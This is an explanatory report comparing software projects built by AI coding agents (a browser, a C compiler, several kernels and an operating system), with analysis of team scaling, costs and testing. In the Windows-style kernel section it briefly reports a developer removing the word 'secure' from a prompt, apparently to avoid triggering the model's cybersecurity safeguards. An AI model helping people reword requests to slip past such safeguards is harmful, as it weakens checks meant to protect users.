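Agents can get around some of this by testing parts as ordinary programs. A file can stand in for the disk, so that a test can save a document, discard everything in memory, and see whether the file system finds the document again. Another test can feed the network code packets with one missing and two in the wrong order. *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II* reports that the earlier model found bugs in its small kernel this way, including some in which two activities interfered with each other. But code that sets up the processor's memory tables or responds to a real interrupt depends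 on the machine itself, so an agent needs an emulator or a real computer to test it properly.

The lead might therefore start a few agents on a minimal kernel that boots and prints text, while others write the parts they can test separately. Agents would later connect those parts to the kernel one at a time. The first stage could be short. According to *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, Fable 5 produced the core in that time, but the system needed another eight days of work, much of it debugging, to run a few simple Microsoft programs. These figures are only a rough guide, because a different model did the later work and running existing Windows programs is a special goal, but they suggest that most of the time goes into making a kernel work with other software.

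Connecting the parts is harder than combining theorems because agents can misunderstand a software interface more easily. In Lean, a statement has an exact meaning, so if two agents read it differently, the checker rejects the proof that uses it incorrectly. The statement may still be the wrong one for the project. Suppose the lead asks for a function called write_block, which saves a block of data to the disk. The agent writing the driver makes the function return as soon as the disk has accepted the data, but the agent writing the file system assumes that the data is in permanent storage by then. Both parts pass their own tests, and the fault appears only when the power fails before the data is permanently stored.

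New code can also break old code. When Anthropic had Claude agents write another large program, new features frequently broke existing ones near the end of the project, so the engineer in charge added automatic tests for each change. For an operating system, such a test might build the whole system, boot it in an emulator and try its main functions. If that took two minutes and the team tested one change at a time, it could merge 720 changes a day, or 5,760 in eight days. A thousand agents working throughout would average fewer than six merges each. To merge more, the team could test changes in groups of ten and look for the faulty change only when a group failed, or test several versions in parallel. It would then have to make sure that changes tested separately also worked together.

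Late changes of plan would also require more rework in an operating system than in a proof. On the seventh day of the August run, the structure of the proof changed, and the number of theorems that the final result depended on fell for a time. No work was lost, because a proved theorem remains true even when the argument around it changes. But if the lead decided on the sixth day that the kernel should use several processor cores instead of one, agents would have to re-examine all the code that changes shared data, including parts that other agents had finished and tested days before.

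## How does it compare with earlier systems written by AI agents?

Agents had produced a web browser, a C compiler and two kernels in 2026 before Anthropic showed its operating system. Anthropic's system has a wider range of parts than any of these, and it boots on a laptop, while both kernels have run only in an emulator. But about 2,000 agents worked on the browser at once, and each kernel can run some existing Windows or Linux programs. Nobody has reported that Anthropic's system can run such programs.

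### A browser by 2,000 agents

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, announced its browser, FastRender, in January 2026. The engineer Wilson Lin had started it in November as a personal project to test how well the newest models handled a very complex task. A browser suited this test because public standards describe how it should behave, and anyone can see whether a page looks right. Single agents made good progress, so Cursor adopted the project and gave Lin the computing power to run many agents at once. In an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin explains that the main aim was to improve the harness, and that Cursor never intended the browser for everyday use.

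Lin found that OpenAI's general models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 worked better for the team than the company's specialised coding model. Some agents planned the work and others carried it out, and about 300 ran on each large machine. The longest run lasted about a week, and the whole research project took about three weeks. The agents wrote more than a million lines of Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error, and saved their changes nearly 30,000 times. Lin recalled a peak of thousands of saves an hour, which can't have lasted long, since even 1,000 an hour would reach 30,000 in 30 hours.

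Cursor doesn't appear to have published the cost, but *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) quotes Cursor's own post, which mentions trillions of tokens. Even at $0.20 per million, Fable 5.2's price for cached text, one trillion tokens would cost $200,000. During the interview, Lin showed one group of agents working on page styles. After 46 hours, its status line showed two token counts, 12.9 billion and 514 million, presumably for input and output.

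Nobody could steer a run after it had started, and Lin could only stop it. Before it started, people wrote the instructions, put copies of the web standards in the project's folder, and supplied reference images. The agents could take a screenshot of a page, measure how far it differed from the reference, and change the code to reduce the difference.

In the interview, Lin loaded pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, and Willison judged them all usable but a little slow to load. JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, didn't work. An agent had switched it off because other agents were still writing the code that runs it. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, claimed only that the browser "kind of works".

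Critics objected mainly to the phrase "from scratch". The agents had copied in Taffy, an existing library that calculates where the boxes on a page should go, a central part of a browser's job. They had also added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, although other agents were already writing one. Lin said the agent responsible needed JavaScript for its own task and didn't want to wait. The instructions didn't specify which parts the agents should write themselves, and Lin said they should perhaps have written some of the borrowed ones. The agents behind Anthropic's system could have done the same when faced with a delay if they had internet access.

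The size of the project also drew doubts. Later in January, Willison described a browser project in which one engineer directed a single agent. After three days, it had a basic but solid program for displaying pages, written in 20,000 lines of Rust, about a fiftieth of the code that Cursor's agents wrote. Cursor's browser may well have handled more of the web's features, but the smaller project makes a million lines look much less impressive.

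### A compiler with an existing one to check it

In February, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published a C compiler that 16 agents had written in Rust. It was meant to build the Linux kernel for several types of processor, using no outside code except Rust's standard library. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the task had served as a test for each model in the Claude 4 series. Early models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any big real program. Opus 4.6, the model used for the February compiler, was the first whose compiler could build Linux.

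The agents worked for two weeks without a lead. Each ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended, and it chose its own next task, usually the most obvious remaining problem. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to the shared Git repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git rejected the second file and that agent had to choose again. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The agents wrote 140 million output tokens, about a quarter of what Lin's one group of agents seems to have written in 46 hours.

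This arrangement worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate tests to fix. It broke down when they reached the Linux kernel, because one wrongly compiled file can stop the whole kernel from booting. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's work.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that already builds Linux correctly. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the files in that selection were fine. If it failed, the agent could compile half of the selection with GCC instead and try again. Six rounds would find one bad file among 64. Each agent received a different selection and therefore tended to find a different bug. Agents writing a new operating system can't easily use this method. Two C compilers should produce interchangeable results from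 the same file, but a file from the Linux kernel won't fit into a kernel with a different internal design.

Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' environment and did not direct their daily work. He found good test collections, watched for mistakes, and wrote new tests to catch them. Because the agents had no sense of time and would run tests for hours, the harness offered a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Given this work, InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is right to qualify its claim of no human intervention.

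The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines. It can build the Postgres database, the game Doom, and a version of Linux that boots on three processor families. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test collections. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't download existing code as Cursor's agents did.

The compiler also has well-documented weaknesses. Programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations off. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. PC processors start in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so on PCs it leaves that code to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but the repairs kept breaking other features.

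Chris Lattner, who created the widely used Clang compiler, called the code a competent textbook implementation in a review for his company, Modular. He thought a strong student team might produce something similar early in a project, before years of refinement. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) highlights another of Lattner's points, that design and stewardship matter more once AI can do the implementation.

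### A Windows-style kernel in 38 minutes

Matt Suiche, whose company Tolmo builds agents for security work, wanted a version of the Windows kernel in Rust. He first gave Opus 4.8 an instruction of two short sentences, asking for a kernel that was compatible, modern, secure and well documented. After 78 seconds he switched to Fable 5 and deleted the word "secure", apparently to avoid triggering that model's cybersecurity safeguards.

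A single agent then wrote the core in one stretch. Fable 5 began with a list of tasks in order of dependency, from basic data structures through interrupts, memory and the scheduler to input and output. It worked down the list and ran its first test in the emulator half an hour later. While writing the interrupt code, it noticed that the kernel has to report to the interrupt controller before switching to another program. If the kernel switched first, the report would wait until the interrupted program ran again, and the machine could hang without timer signals in the meantime.

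*Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* reports that the model wrote about 407,000 tokens and read 27.5 million from the cache, including those used in 13 minutes of later fixes. At Fable 5.2's prices, those tokens would cost about $22, excluding any charge for storing text in the cache.

This kernel passed its 14 built-in tests but couldn't load or run a program. Opus 4.8 added that ability over the next eight days, making about 1,290 edits to existing files, compared with Fable 5's 18. Fable 5 wrote roughly 40% of the new code in 3% of the project's turns, because most of the later turns went into finding out why something didn't work.

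To run a Windows program, the kernel reads the file, looks up the names of the system functions the program needs, and connects each to a handwritten replacement. A program works only if every function it calls has a good enough replacement. Three small Microsoft tools, including one that sorts text, run to completion. The Windows command prompt starts and exits but can't yet carry out arbitrary commands. The kernel can also load some real Windows drivers. It keeps its files only in memory and has run only in an emulator.

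Volunteers have been writing ReactOS, an open-source system compatible with Windows, since the 1990s, so the article overstates the model's achievement when it says the problem had no earlier solutions to copy. *Developer vibe codes Windows 11 alternative operating system* (Tyson, 2026) covers LiberNT, another AI-written system in the style of Windows, which appeared ten days after Fable 5.2.

### Ginux and human-directed engineering

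On 27 October 2026, Gregory Kurtzer released Ginux, a new kernel that can run unmodified Linux programs. Kurtzer co-founded CentOS and later started Rocky Linux, two versions of Linux that many companies run on their servers. One agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote Ginux in eleven days, in a single continuous task in Codex, the company's programming tool. The code is about 139,000 lines long, including tests, and using the model cost about $8,000.

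Compatibility with Linux is a demanding standard. To write to a file, a program puts the number 1 in a particular register, puts the file's number and the data's address in others, and calls the kernel. Ginux has to read those registers exactly as Linux does and return the same result, or the same error number if something goes wrong. Thousands of existing programs depend on such details, and Kurtzer couldn't ask their developers to change them.

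In *Ginux*, Kurtzer calls the method human-directed agentic engineering. It has two loops, one inside the other. In the outer loop, a person decides what the system should do, sets its architecture and constraints, and defines gates, which are tests the work must pass before it continues. The person then looks at how the system behaves and accepts the result, corrects the course or changes the priorities. The agent runs the inner loop without waiting for anyone. It writes code, starts the system in an emulator, measures and diagnoses what went wrong, revises the code, and repeats earlier tests to check that it hasn't broken anything.

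Kurtzer, rather than the agents, made the decisions that depended on knowing how Linux should behave. One concerned how programs start other programs. On Linux, a program usually does this by copying itself and then replacing the copy with the new program. If a kernel mistakenly lets the copy share memory with the original, a simple command may still print the right answer even though a value in the original program has changed. Kurtzer reports that faults in these steps were among those that took expertise to recognise, and warns that many failures produce believable output.

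The gates had to be hard to pass by accident, so Kurtzer chose systemd, the first program Rocky Linux starts, because it launches everything else and uses many kernel features. Prakash (2026) adds in *Rocky Linux Creator Built a New "Not Linux" Kernel in 11 Days* that running real systems such as Rocky Linux exposed bugs that artificial tests had missed.

Kurtzer also refused to edit the code by hand. The fullest press account, 虎嗅网's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026), reports that Kurtzer closed the code editor to resist the temptation. When a large piece of code was unsatisfactory, Kurtzer gave the agent new guidance, and the agent itself often deleted the code. The agent still needed frequent correction. When asked how to keep an agent on course, Kurtzer said to set a lot of gates.

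Ginux starts directly from a PC's firmware, with no Linux kernel underneath, and boots Rocky Linux 10 to a text login. It can also divide a machine into isolated areas, each with its own programs, memory and files. In a test on an emulated PC with one processor core, Rocky Linux was ready for login in 12.9 seconds on Ginux and 42.6 seconds on the Linux kernel. Ginux had an advantage in this test because its kernel was already loaded and its files were already in memory. In three short benchmarks of the processor, memory and task switching, the two kernels mostly performed within about 15% of each other.

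All of this happened in an emulator. Prakash points out that Ginux doesn't support physical machines, graphics chips or NVMe, the type of disk in most modern laptops. No outside expert has checked its security. Kurtzer presents it as a research prototype. He argues that Linux's lasting advantages are its hardware support, community and decades of maintenance, which an agent can't produce in eleven days.

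Kurtzer also says the project would have failed without expert guidance. That is plausible, given how often the agent went off course, but nobody repeated the project without guidance for comparison. If the engineer in Anthropic's demonstration asked for a prototype and then left the agents alone, Fable 5.2 had to make the architectural decisions itself, and the demonstration would be strong evidence on this point. The coverage doesn't make clear whether that happened.

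### What is new in the Fable 5.2 system

The table compares the five projects. Costs cover only model use, and "not published" means the available accounts don't give the information.

| | Cursor's browser | C compiler | Windows-style kernel | Ginux | Fable 5.2 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Web browser, as a test of the harness | Compiler that can build Linux | Windows-compatible kernel | Linux-compatible kernel | Prototype operating system |
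| Model | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | About 2,000 at once | 16 | One for the core | One | More than 1,000; number at once not published |
| Time | About three weeks; longest run about a week | Two weeks | 38 minutes, then eight days | 11 days | About eight days |
| Cost | Not published | Just under $20,000 | Not published | About $8,000 | Not published |
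| Lines of code | Over 1,000,000 | About 100,000 | About 5,100 in the core | About 139,000, with tests | Not published |
| Human direction | Instructions, standards and reference images; no steering during runs | Harness and tests, improved along the way | A two-sentence goal and the choice of models; later guidance not published | Architecture, gates, review and frequent correction | A request for a prototype; the rest not published |
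| What worked | Displays real web pages | Builds Linux for three processor families | Runs three small Windows tools | Boots Rocky Linux 10 to a text login | Boots on a laptop, with windows, storage, network and installer |
| What was missing | JavaScript; speed | Fast output; reliable assembler and linker; 16-bit code | Permanent files; most Windows programs | Physical hardware; security audit | Not published |

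The clearest advance in Anthropic's system is its range of parts. The two earlier kernels manage programs, memory and files but have no desktop, and Ginux relies on Rocky Linux for almost everything a user would type or read. Anthropic's agents had to make a kernel, a window system, a login screen and an installer work as one product. They had more freedom in one respect, because they could rewrite either side of an interface, such as the text editor or the file system it used. Ginux had to run existing programs, so booting Rocky Linux may well have required a more exact kernel than anything in Anthropic's video.

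Booting on a laptop is also new among these projects, although WinFuture attributes the claim to Anthropic. Agents can't test on a laptop as easily as in an emulator. Somebody may have had to start the laptop from a USB stick and describe what happened, or the team may have connected equipment that let the agents run the tests themselves.

In January, Cursor had already managed both a team of more than 1,000 agents and a week of work without steering, with much older models. Its agents hadn't attempted a kernel, though, and the two kernels before Anthropic's had each relied on a single agent for their core. The size of Anthropic's team is therefore interesting mainly because its work included a kernel, though a few agents may have written that kernel while hundreds of others worked on the desktop.

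The cost can't be compared yet. The team may have written far fewer output tokens than the 1,000-agent Fermat team, which wrote two billion. If it wrote as many, those tokens alone would have cost $80,000 at Fable 5.2's normal price, ten times the bill for Ginux.

Outsiders can download the browser, the compiler and Ginux, and some of the faults in the table are public because people tried the programs or read the code. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to make a similar list for its system.

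## Do a thousand agents do better than one?

Anthropic hasn't reported how far a single Fable 5.2 agent would get with the same request, so we can't tell from the demonstration how much the other agents added. Researchers have compared single agents with teams on smaller programs, mostly with 20 subagents or fewer. In those tests, a team sometimes finishes sooner or writes a slightly better program, but it costs several times as much, and a single agent with the same budget usually does about as well. Teams do best on long, hard projects like the one Anthropic chose.

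### The limit on speed

The obvious reason to use many agents is that they can write different parts at the same time. They also lose less time to waiting, because the others keep working while one agent sits through a ten-minute test. How much time a team saves depends on how much of the job it can divide. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967. If agents can share a fraction p of the work evenly, and the rest has to happen one step after another, n agents speed up the job by a factor of

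1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose an operating system would take one agent 100 days. Five of those days would go to steps that must be done in order, such as getting the kernel to boot before anyone can run the window system on it. Agents can share the other 95 days of work, so p is 0.95. Ten agents would finish in 14.5 days, 100 agents in just under six days, and 1,000 agents in about 5.1 days, a speed-up of 19.6. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 saves about 20 hours, and no team, however large, can finish in less than five days.

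*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on teams of up to five agents, which had 20 small programming tasks to complete. In one version 18 of the tasks were independent, and in another 16 depended on other tasks. Teams gained most on the independent tasks, as the formula predicts, though they usually fell short of the limit. On the dependent tasks, they were only 13% faster on average than a single agent and used almost six times as many tokens.

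Amdahl's formula leaves out the time agents spend dealing with each other. *Avalon-M1* (2026) adds it by assuming that each contact takes a fixed share of an agent's time. If that share is 0.1% and all 1,000 agents keep in touch with one another, each spends 99.9% of its time on its 999 contacts, and the team does only as much work as one agent alone. In a reporting tree, where agents deal only with those directly above and below them, the average agent keeps 99.8% of its time for work. But that average is the same for every tree, including one in which a single lead has 999 direct contacts and almost no time for work.

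### Merging, sharing and reviewing

A team also creates work that a single agent wouldn't have. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports on developers who ran several agents at once. One let agents do overlapping work in the same project, then spent more time reconciling the results than it would have taken to do the work in sequence. Most of the others divided their projects so that agents wouldn't touch the same files.

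Agents working on separate files can still interfere with each other if they share a machine. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a case in which one subagent made a test file for Markdown, a text format, and a second subagent working on a different format replaced it. The first kept using the wrong file without noticing. Another subagent replaced the machine's copy of Git, so later commands ran the altered version. Anthropic avoided this kind of accident in its 1,000-agent proof by giving every agent its own virtual machine.

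Finished work can also pile up. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 30,000 Claude Opus 4.5 agents turned a 500-page mathematics textbook into computer-checked proofs in a week. All changes passed through one queue, which tested them one at a time. Some waited so long that they no longer fitted the current version, and the agents had to fix and resubmit them.

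Independent code review is a better reason to use more than one agent. An agent that has spent hours on a piece of code has all its earlier reasoning in its context window, including any wrong assumption it started from. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports that Clement Pang, who develops a system for running large numbers of agents, finds that reviewers who never saw the discussion behind the code regularly spot an option the original agent hadn't considered.

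But if all the reviewers use the same model, they may miss the same bugs. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30% of the bugs. If their misses are independent, only 2.7% of the bugs get past all three. If they all miss the same ones, 30% do, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first didn't. In an operating system, for example, a disk can accept a write before it has permanently stored the data. A model that treats the data as safe at that point could make this mistake in both the disk driver and the file system, then approve the code for both.

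### Cursor's trials

While Cursor was preparing for its browser project, a team of twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. In Cursor's post about the project, Lin explains that all the agents at first had equal status and chose their tasks from a shared file, which they had to lock before claiming a task. Some agents held the lock for too long or didn't release it, and others failed while holding it.

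Cursor then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file, and the system rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since that agent read it. This was more reliable, but no agent was responsible for the difficult tasks, so the agents avoided them and made small, safe changes instead. The work continued for long periods without progress.

Separating planners from workers solved most of this. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker finished its assigned task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that checked every agent's work and resolved conflicts, but dropped it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

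Mieczkowski and colleagues found much the same on a small scale. Teams whose tasks were assigned in advance worked a median of 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, compared with 0.88 times for teams that chose their own tasks. Agents in the self-assigning teams overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the parts they needed existed. Teams with fixed assignments waited longer for their slowest member, but only by about a second per round.

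In July 2026, Cursor tested a redesigned system against the one from January. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that each system's team of agents tried to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual, with the same models and the same time. In the runs that used the model Grok 4.5, the old team saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the new team's pace, but it also ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, and Cursor paused it. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, accounted for 7,771 of the conflicts. Planners who didn't know about each other had set up three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries. The new team had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of a hidden test suite.

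In the redesign, planners made the main design decisions themselves, so that two groups of workers wouldn't settle the same question differently. A neutral agent resolved conflicts, and another agent split up files that had grown too large. Several reviewers checked the work, some with different information and some running on different models, which made them less likely to share the same mistakes. In the runs that Fable 5 planned, both the old and the new team eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. A large number of agents, changes or lines can therefore be a sign of poor coordination.

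Lin suspects that the teams work well more because each agent's context window holds only what its job requires than because the agents work in parallel. If that's right, a project might get most of the benefit from a handful of agents. The trial can't settle this because it compared two teams. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone, but it graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality. It published the code from the solo Opus 4.8 run, which Lin thought looked great at first glance.

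### One agent against a team

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran the closest controlled test to Anthropic's project in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*. They asked OpenAI's models to build complete programs and scored the results with hidden tests. An agent either worked alone or could start up to 20 subagents. On 30 randomly chosen programs from each of two benchmarks, agents that could start subagents passed between 1 and 5 percentage points more of the tests than agents working alone, but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. Repeating a run with the same setup changed the score by about 7 points on average, so a single comparison on one program would prove very little.

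Teams took an early lead on one benchmark, passing 47% of its tests in the first five minutes, compared with 17% for single agents. Those tests check each module on its own. The other benchmark tests the whole program, so nothing passes until an agent has written the file that connects the modules, and teams wrote that file later than single agents did. An operating system is more like the second case, since most of its parts are useless until the kernel boots.

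Teams did better on the harder programs, and much of the difference came from checking. In one task, agents had to rebuild a database tool called atlas and could run the original to see how it behaved. A single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol stopped when its program passed 47% of the hidden tests, while a team's program passed 77%. The single agent reached 75% when the researchers told it to try all the original's functions before writing any code and to check its own program against the results.

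With the later GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% without that instruction, and subagents added only 2 points. Across 16 hard programs, the average gain from using a team fell from 8.8 points with the earlier model to 2.8 with Sol, because Sol checked more of its own work. Lyu and colleagues saw similar patterns in a smaller test with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. These results suggest that a single Fable 5.2 agent might come closer to matching a team than single agents did with earlier models. Agents building a new operating system also have no original to compare it with. On the benchmark that supplied only a written specification, harder programs didn't benefit more from a team.

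The best evidence for teams comes from much longer runs. The researchers picked three hard programs and told the agents to carry on whenever they stopped, with single agents running for up to 20 hours. At equal cost, single agents led at first, but then spent hours making small edits to the same code with little improvement. Teams overtook them clearly on one program and narrowly on another, and fell behind on the third. On the program where the team led clearly, a single agent had written all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team had divided its code among 22 files.

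A single agent can get part of that advantage. When the researchers cleared one agent's context every three hours and let it continue from its own code, it made faster early progress than an agent that kept its old conversation. It also did about as well as a new team that started from the same code and spent the same amount. This fits Lin's suspicion about context. An eight-day project is far longer than any of these runs, so fresh contexts probably matter even more there, whether they come from a thousand agents or one that keeps restarting.

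Other tests have found bigger gains. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), doubling a single agent's step limit made little difference, but a coordinated team raised one model's score by more than 25 points on PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers. The self-organising team in *TheBotCompany* (2026) beat the same model working alone by about 10 points on software projects, with the gain coming mostly from the difficult ones. On one project, the team scored 62.9 and the single agent 80. These tests used weaker models than GPT-6.1 Sol, so the gains may be smaller now.

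The type of task can matter more than the size of the team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with small teams with the same total computing budget. Teams with a lead agent scored 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. All types of team did 39% to 70% worse than single agents at planning tasks in the game Minecraft. Making a wall there takes three actions in a fixed order, and the teams used up their budget on messages about it. Teams also did 2% to 15% worse at fixing reported software bugs, although a typical fix changes only a few lines, which leaves little work to divide.

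Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to worsen results once a single agent succeeds in more than about 45% of cases. That figure may not apply to Fable 5.2, because the study tested models from 2025 and its statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results. The more useful part of the study is that it gave single agents and teams equal budgets. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) did the same for questions that take several steps to answer, and found that single agents usually matched or beat teams. Many reported advantages of teams may simply come from larger budgets.

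There's no single best number of agents either. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied team size from 1 to 32 agents and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in a team of about eight. But the total kept rising as the team grew, so one agent would still be the cheapest choice. That part of the study didn't measure speed or quality.

The two Fermat runs differed in model, tools and starting material as well as in number of agents, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of team size. A controlled test would give teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same model and starting material, and compare them at equal cost as well as equal time.

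### What the eight days may have cost

The second Fermat run allows a rough estimate of the operating system's cost. Its 1,000 agents wrote about two billion output tokens in 28.7 hours, or about 70,000 tokens per agent per hour. At Fable 5.2's normal price of $40 per million, each agent cost about $2.80 per hour. If 1,000 agents had worked at that rate for all 192 hours of the operating system run, they would have written 13.4 billion tokens, for about $535,000. An average of 100 active agents would have cost about $54,000, and an average of ten about $5,400.

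These figures assume that every agent used Fable 5.2 and wrote as quickly as the agents in the proof. Agents working on a kernel may write less, because they have to wait for the system to compile and boot. The estimate also leaves out input tokens. One group of Cursor's browser agents seems to have read about 25 tokens for each token it wrote. At that ratio, input would add an eighth to the bill if all of it came from the cache, at $0.20 per million tokens. If none of it did, input would cost $8 per million and the bill would be six times as large. Anthropic also doesn't pay its own list prices, so its actual cost may be very different.

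The choice of model for the subagents could matter just as much. Cursor's SQLite project cost $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did all the work, and $1,339 when Opus 4.8 did the planning and a cheap model, Composer 2.5, wrote the code. The workers accounted for $9,373 of the first total and $411 of the second.

The textbook project cost about $100,000 for 30,000 agents, or about $3.30 each. At that rate, 1,000 agents would cost about $3,300, less than the estimate for ten agents working continuously for eight days. Working out the cost of Anthropic's run would therefore require knowing how long its agents were active, as well as how many there were.

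## How can an operating system written by agents be tested?

Anthropic's video shows a system that starts and responds to its user. Before trusting it with their files, a buyer would also want to know whether it does what its screens suggest, keeps working under heavy use and after faults, and can resist an attack. Good evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Suppose the kernel sets aside a 4,096-byte page of memory for each incoming network packet and never releases it. The system would still boot, and the Claude sidebar would still answer questions. But during a download at 1,000 packets a second, a laptop with eight gigabytes of memory would run out after about 33 minutes, and an attacker could exhaust the memory sooner by sending packets faster.

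| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What Anthropic's demonstration offers |
|---|---|---|
| It boots | Repeated starts on several machines | It boots on a laptop |
| It does what its screens suggest | Checks behind each screen, such as whether a wrong password really keeps a stranger out of the files | A video of the screens |
| It keeps working under load and after faults | Days of heavy use, full disks, lost connections, power cuts | Nothing published |
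| It resists attack | Hostile input, outside review, proof | Nothing published |

The launch coverage doesn't describe the agents' own tests, which may have produced evidence for the last two claims that Anthropic hasn't shown.

### Tests that agents can run themselves

A unit test calls one function with a known input and checks the result. For example, it might request two free blocks from the file system and check that they are different. Agents can run thousands of unit tests in seconds, but these tests don't reveal faults in how parts work together. Kernel code also often needs a stand-in for the hardware, and the stand-in may be wrong. When Fable 5 wrote a Windows-style kernel for Matt Suiche, one of its 12 unit tests failed because of a mistake in the stand-in. On a real machine, each processor core has its own interrupt level, which determines which interrupts it accepts, but the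 stand-in kept a single level for all the tests running at once. The model found this mistake because it made a test fail, but a stand-in that was more permissive than real hardware would have let faulty code pass.

An automatic boot in an emulator tests the parts together. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes booting a kernel with 14 built-in tests. One checks that a task sleeps for at least as long as it requested, so a kernel that let the task sleep ten times too long would also pass. A boot test can also fail when the kernel is fine. The test script once timed out without any output, and Fable 5 traced the problem to the emulator, which had frozen when it tried to change the terminal's settings while running in the background.

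Emulators can miss errors as well. In C and the less restricted parts of Rust that kernels need, some operations have no defined meaning, such as reading memory before anything has been written to it. Code that uses them may behave differently once the compiler has optimised it, so Fable 5 booted an optimised version of its kernel. It also suggested Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and can detect many such operations.

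To test the desktop, the harness can take screenshots and give them to the model, which can spot a missing button or text that runs over the edge of a window. However, a screenshot of the message "Saved" doesn't confirm that anything was saved.

Agents can test some of the parts that don't appear on screen by comparing the new system with something they already trust. For a file system, this can be a simple list in memory that pairs each file's name with its contents. The test randomly creates, changes, renames and deletes the same files in both, and any difference points to a bug. Agents can also test the network code against a Linux machine, which will reject badly formed messages. But the comparison covers only what the two systems have in common, so a list in memory can't be used to check whether files survive a power cut.

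Random-input testing, or fuzzing, looks for cases nobody thought of. A fuzzer might send millions of packets whose stated length is wrong, or make system calls with random addresses, and watch for a crash. It can miss faults that depend on one exact value. If a packet causes a crash only when a 32-bit field has a particular value, a fuzzer that tries 10,000 random values a second needs about five days on average to find that value. Many fuzzers do better by keeping the inputs that reach new code and varying those, but they still detect crashes much more easily than wrong answers.

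Timing bugs are harder to find because the same input may trigger them only rarely. When Suiche asked what to work on next, Fable 5 proposed testing the scheduler's locks and queues with loom, a Rust tool that runs a piece of code in every possible order. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, which a computer can check quickly, but three can interleave in about 5.6 trillion, so the method suits a single lock much better than a whole kernel.

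### A file system that passes its tests and loses a file

Suppose the text of essay.txt is in block 7,000 of the disk, and the user saves a new version. The file system makes two writes. One puts the new text into a free block, 7,200. The other changes the file's entry to point to block 7,200. The agent that wrote the code put the entry change first.

A test that saves the file and reads it back passes, because both writes finish before the read. It also passes with 10,000 files of different lengths, and it passes after a normal restart because the kernel completes its writes before it shuts down.

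Then the power fails between the two writes. After the restart, the entry points to block 7,200, which still holds part of a photo the user deleted last week. The new text was only in memory, so it is gone. The old text is still in block 7,000, but no entry points to it, and the file system will eventually give that block to another file. If the code had written the text first, the user would have lost only the latest changes, because the entry would still point to the complete old version.

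The risk depends on the gap between the writes. If they are a tenth of a millisecond apart and the user saves once a minute, a random power cut has about one chance in 600,000 of falling between them. If the kernel writes the entry at once but holds the text in memory for five seconds, the chance is one in 12.

A crash test in an emulator can find this fault faster than pulling the plug by hand. The test records every write and rebuilds the disk as it would have looked at each point where the power might fail. It then starts the system from each version of the disk and checks that essay.txt contains either all of the old text or all of the new. With two writes there are only three versions to try, and the one with only the first write exposes the fault.

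Real disks complicate this because they may not store writes in the order they receive them. The corrected code is safe only if it sends a flush command after writing the text and waits for the disk to confirm the flush before changing the entry. Without flushes, any combination of the pending writes may have reached the disk when the power fails. Twenty pending writes allow 1,048,576 combinations, so testers usually try a sample and may miss a harmful combination. Some disks also confirm a flush before finishing it, which an emulated disk may never do.

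### When the same model writes the code and the tests

An agent that overlooks power cuts when it writes a file system may well overlook them again when it writes the tests. It can add thousands of tests that save and read files, all of which pass, without exposing the fault. If two agents run on the same model, having one write tests for the other's code helps less than it would in a human team.

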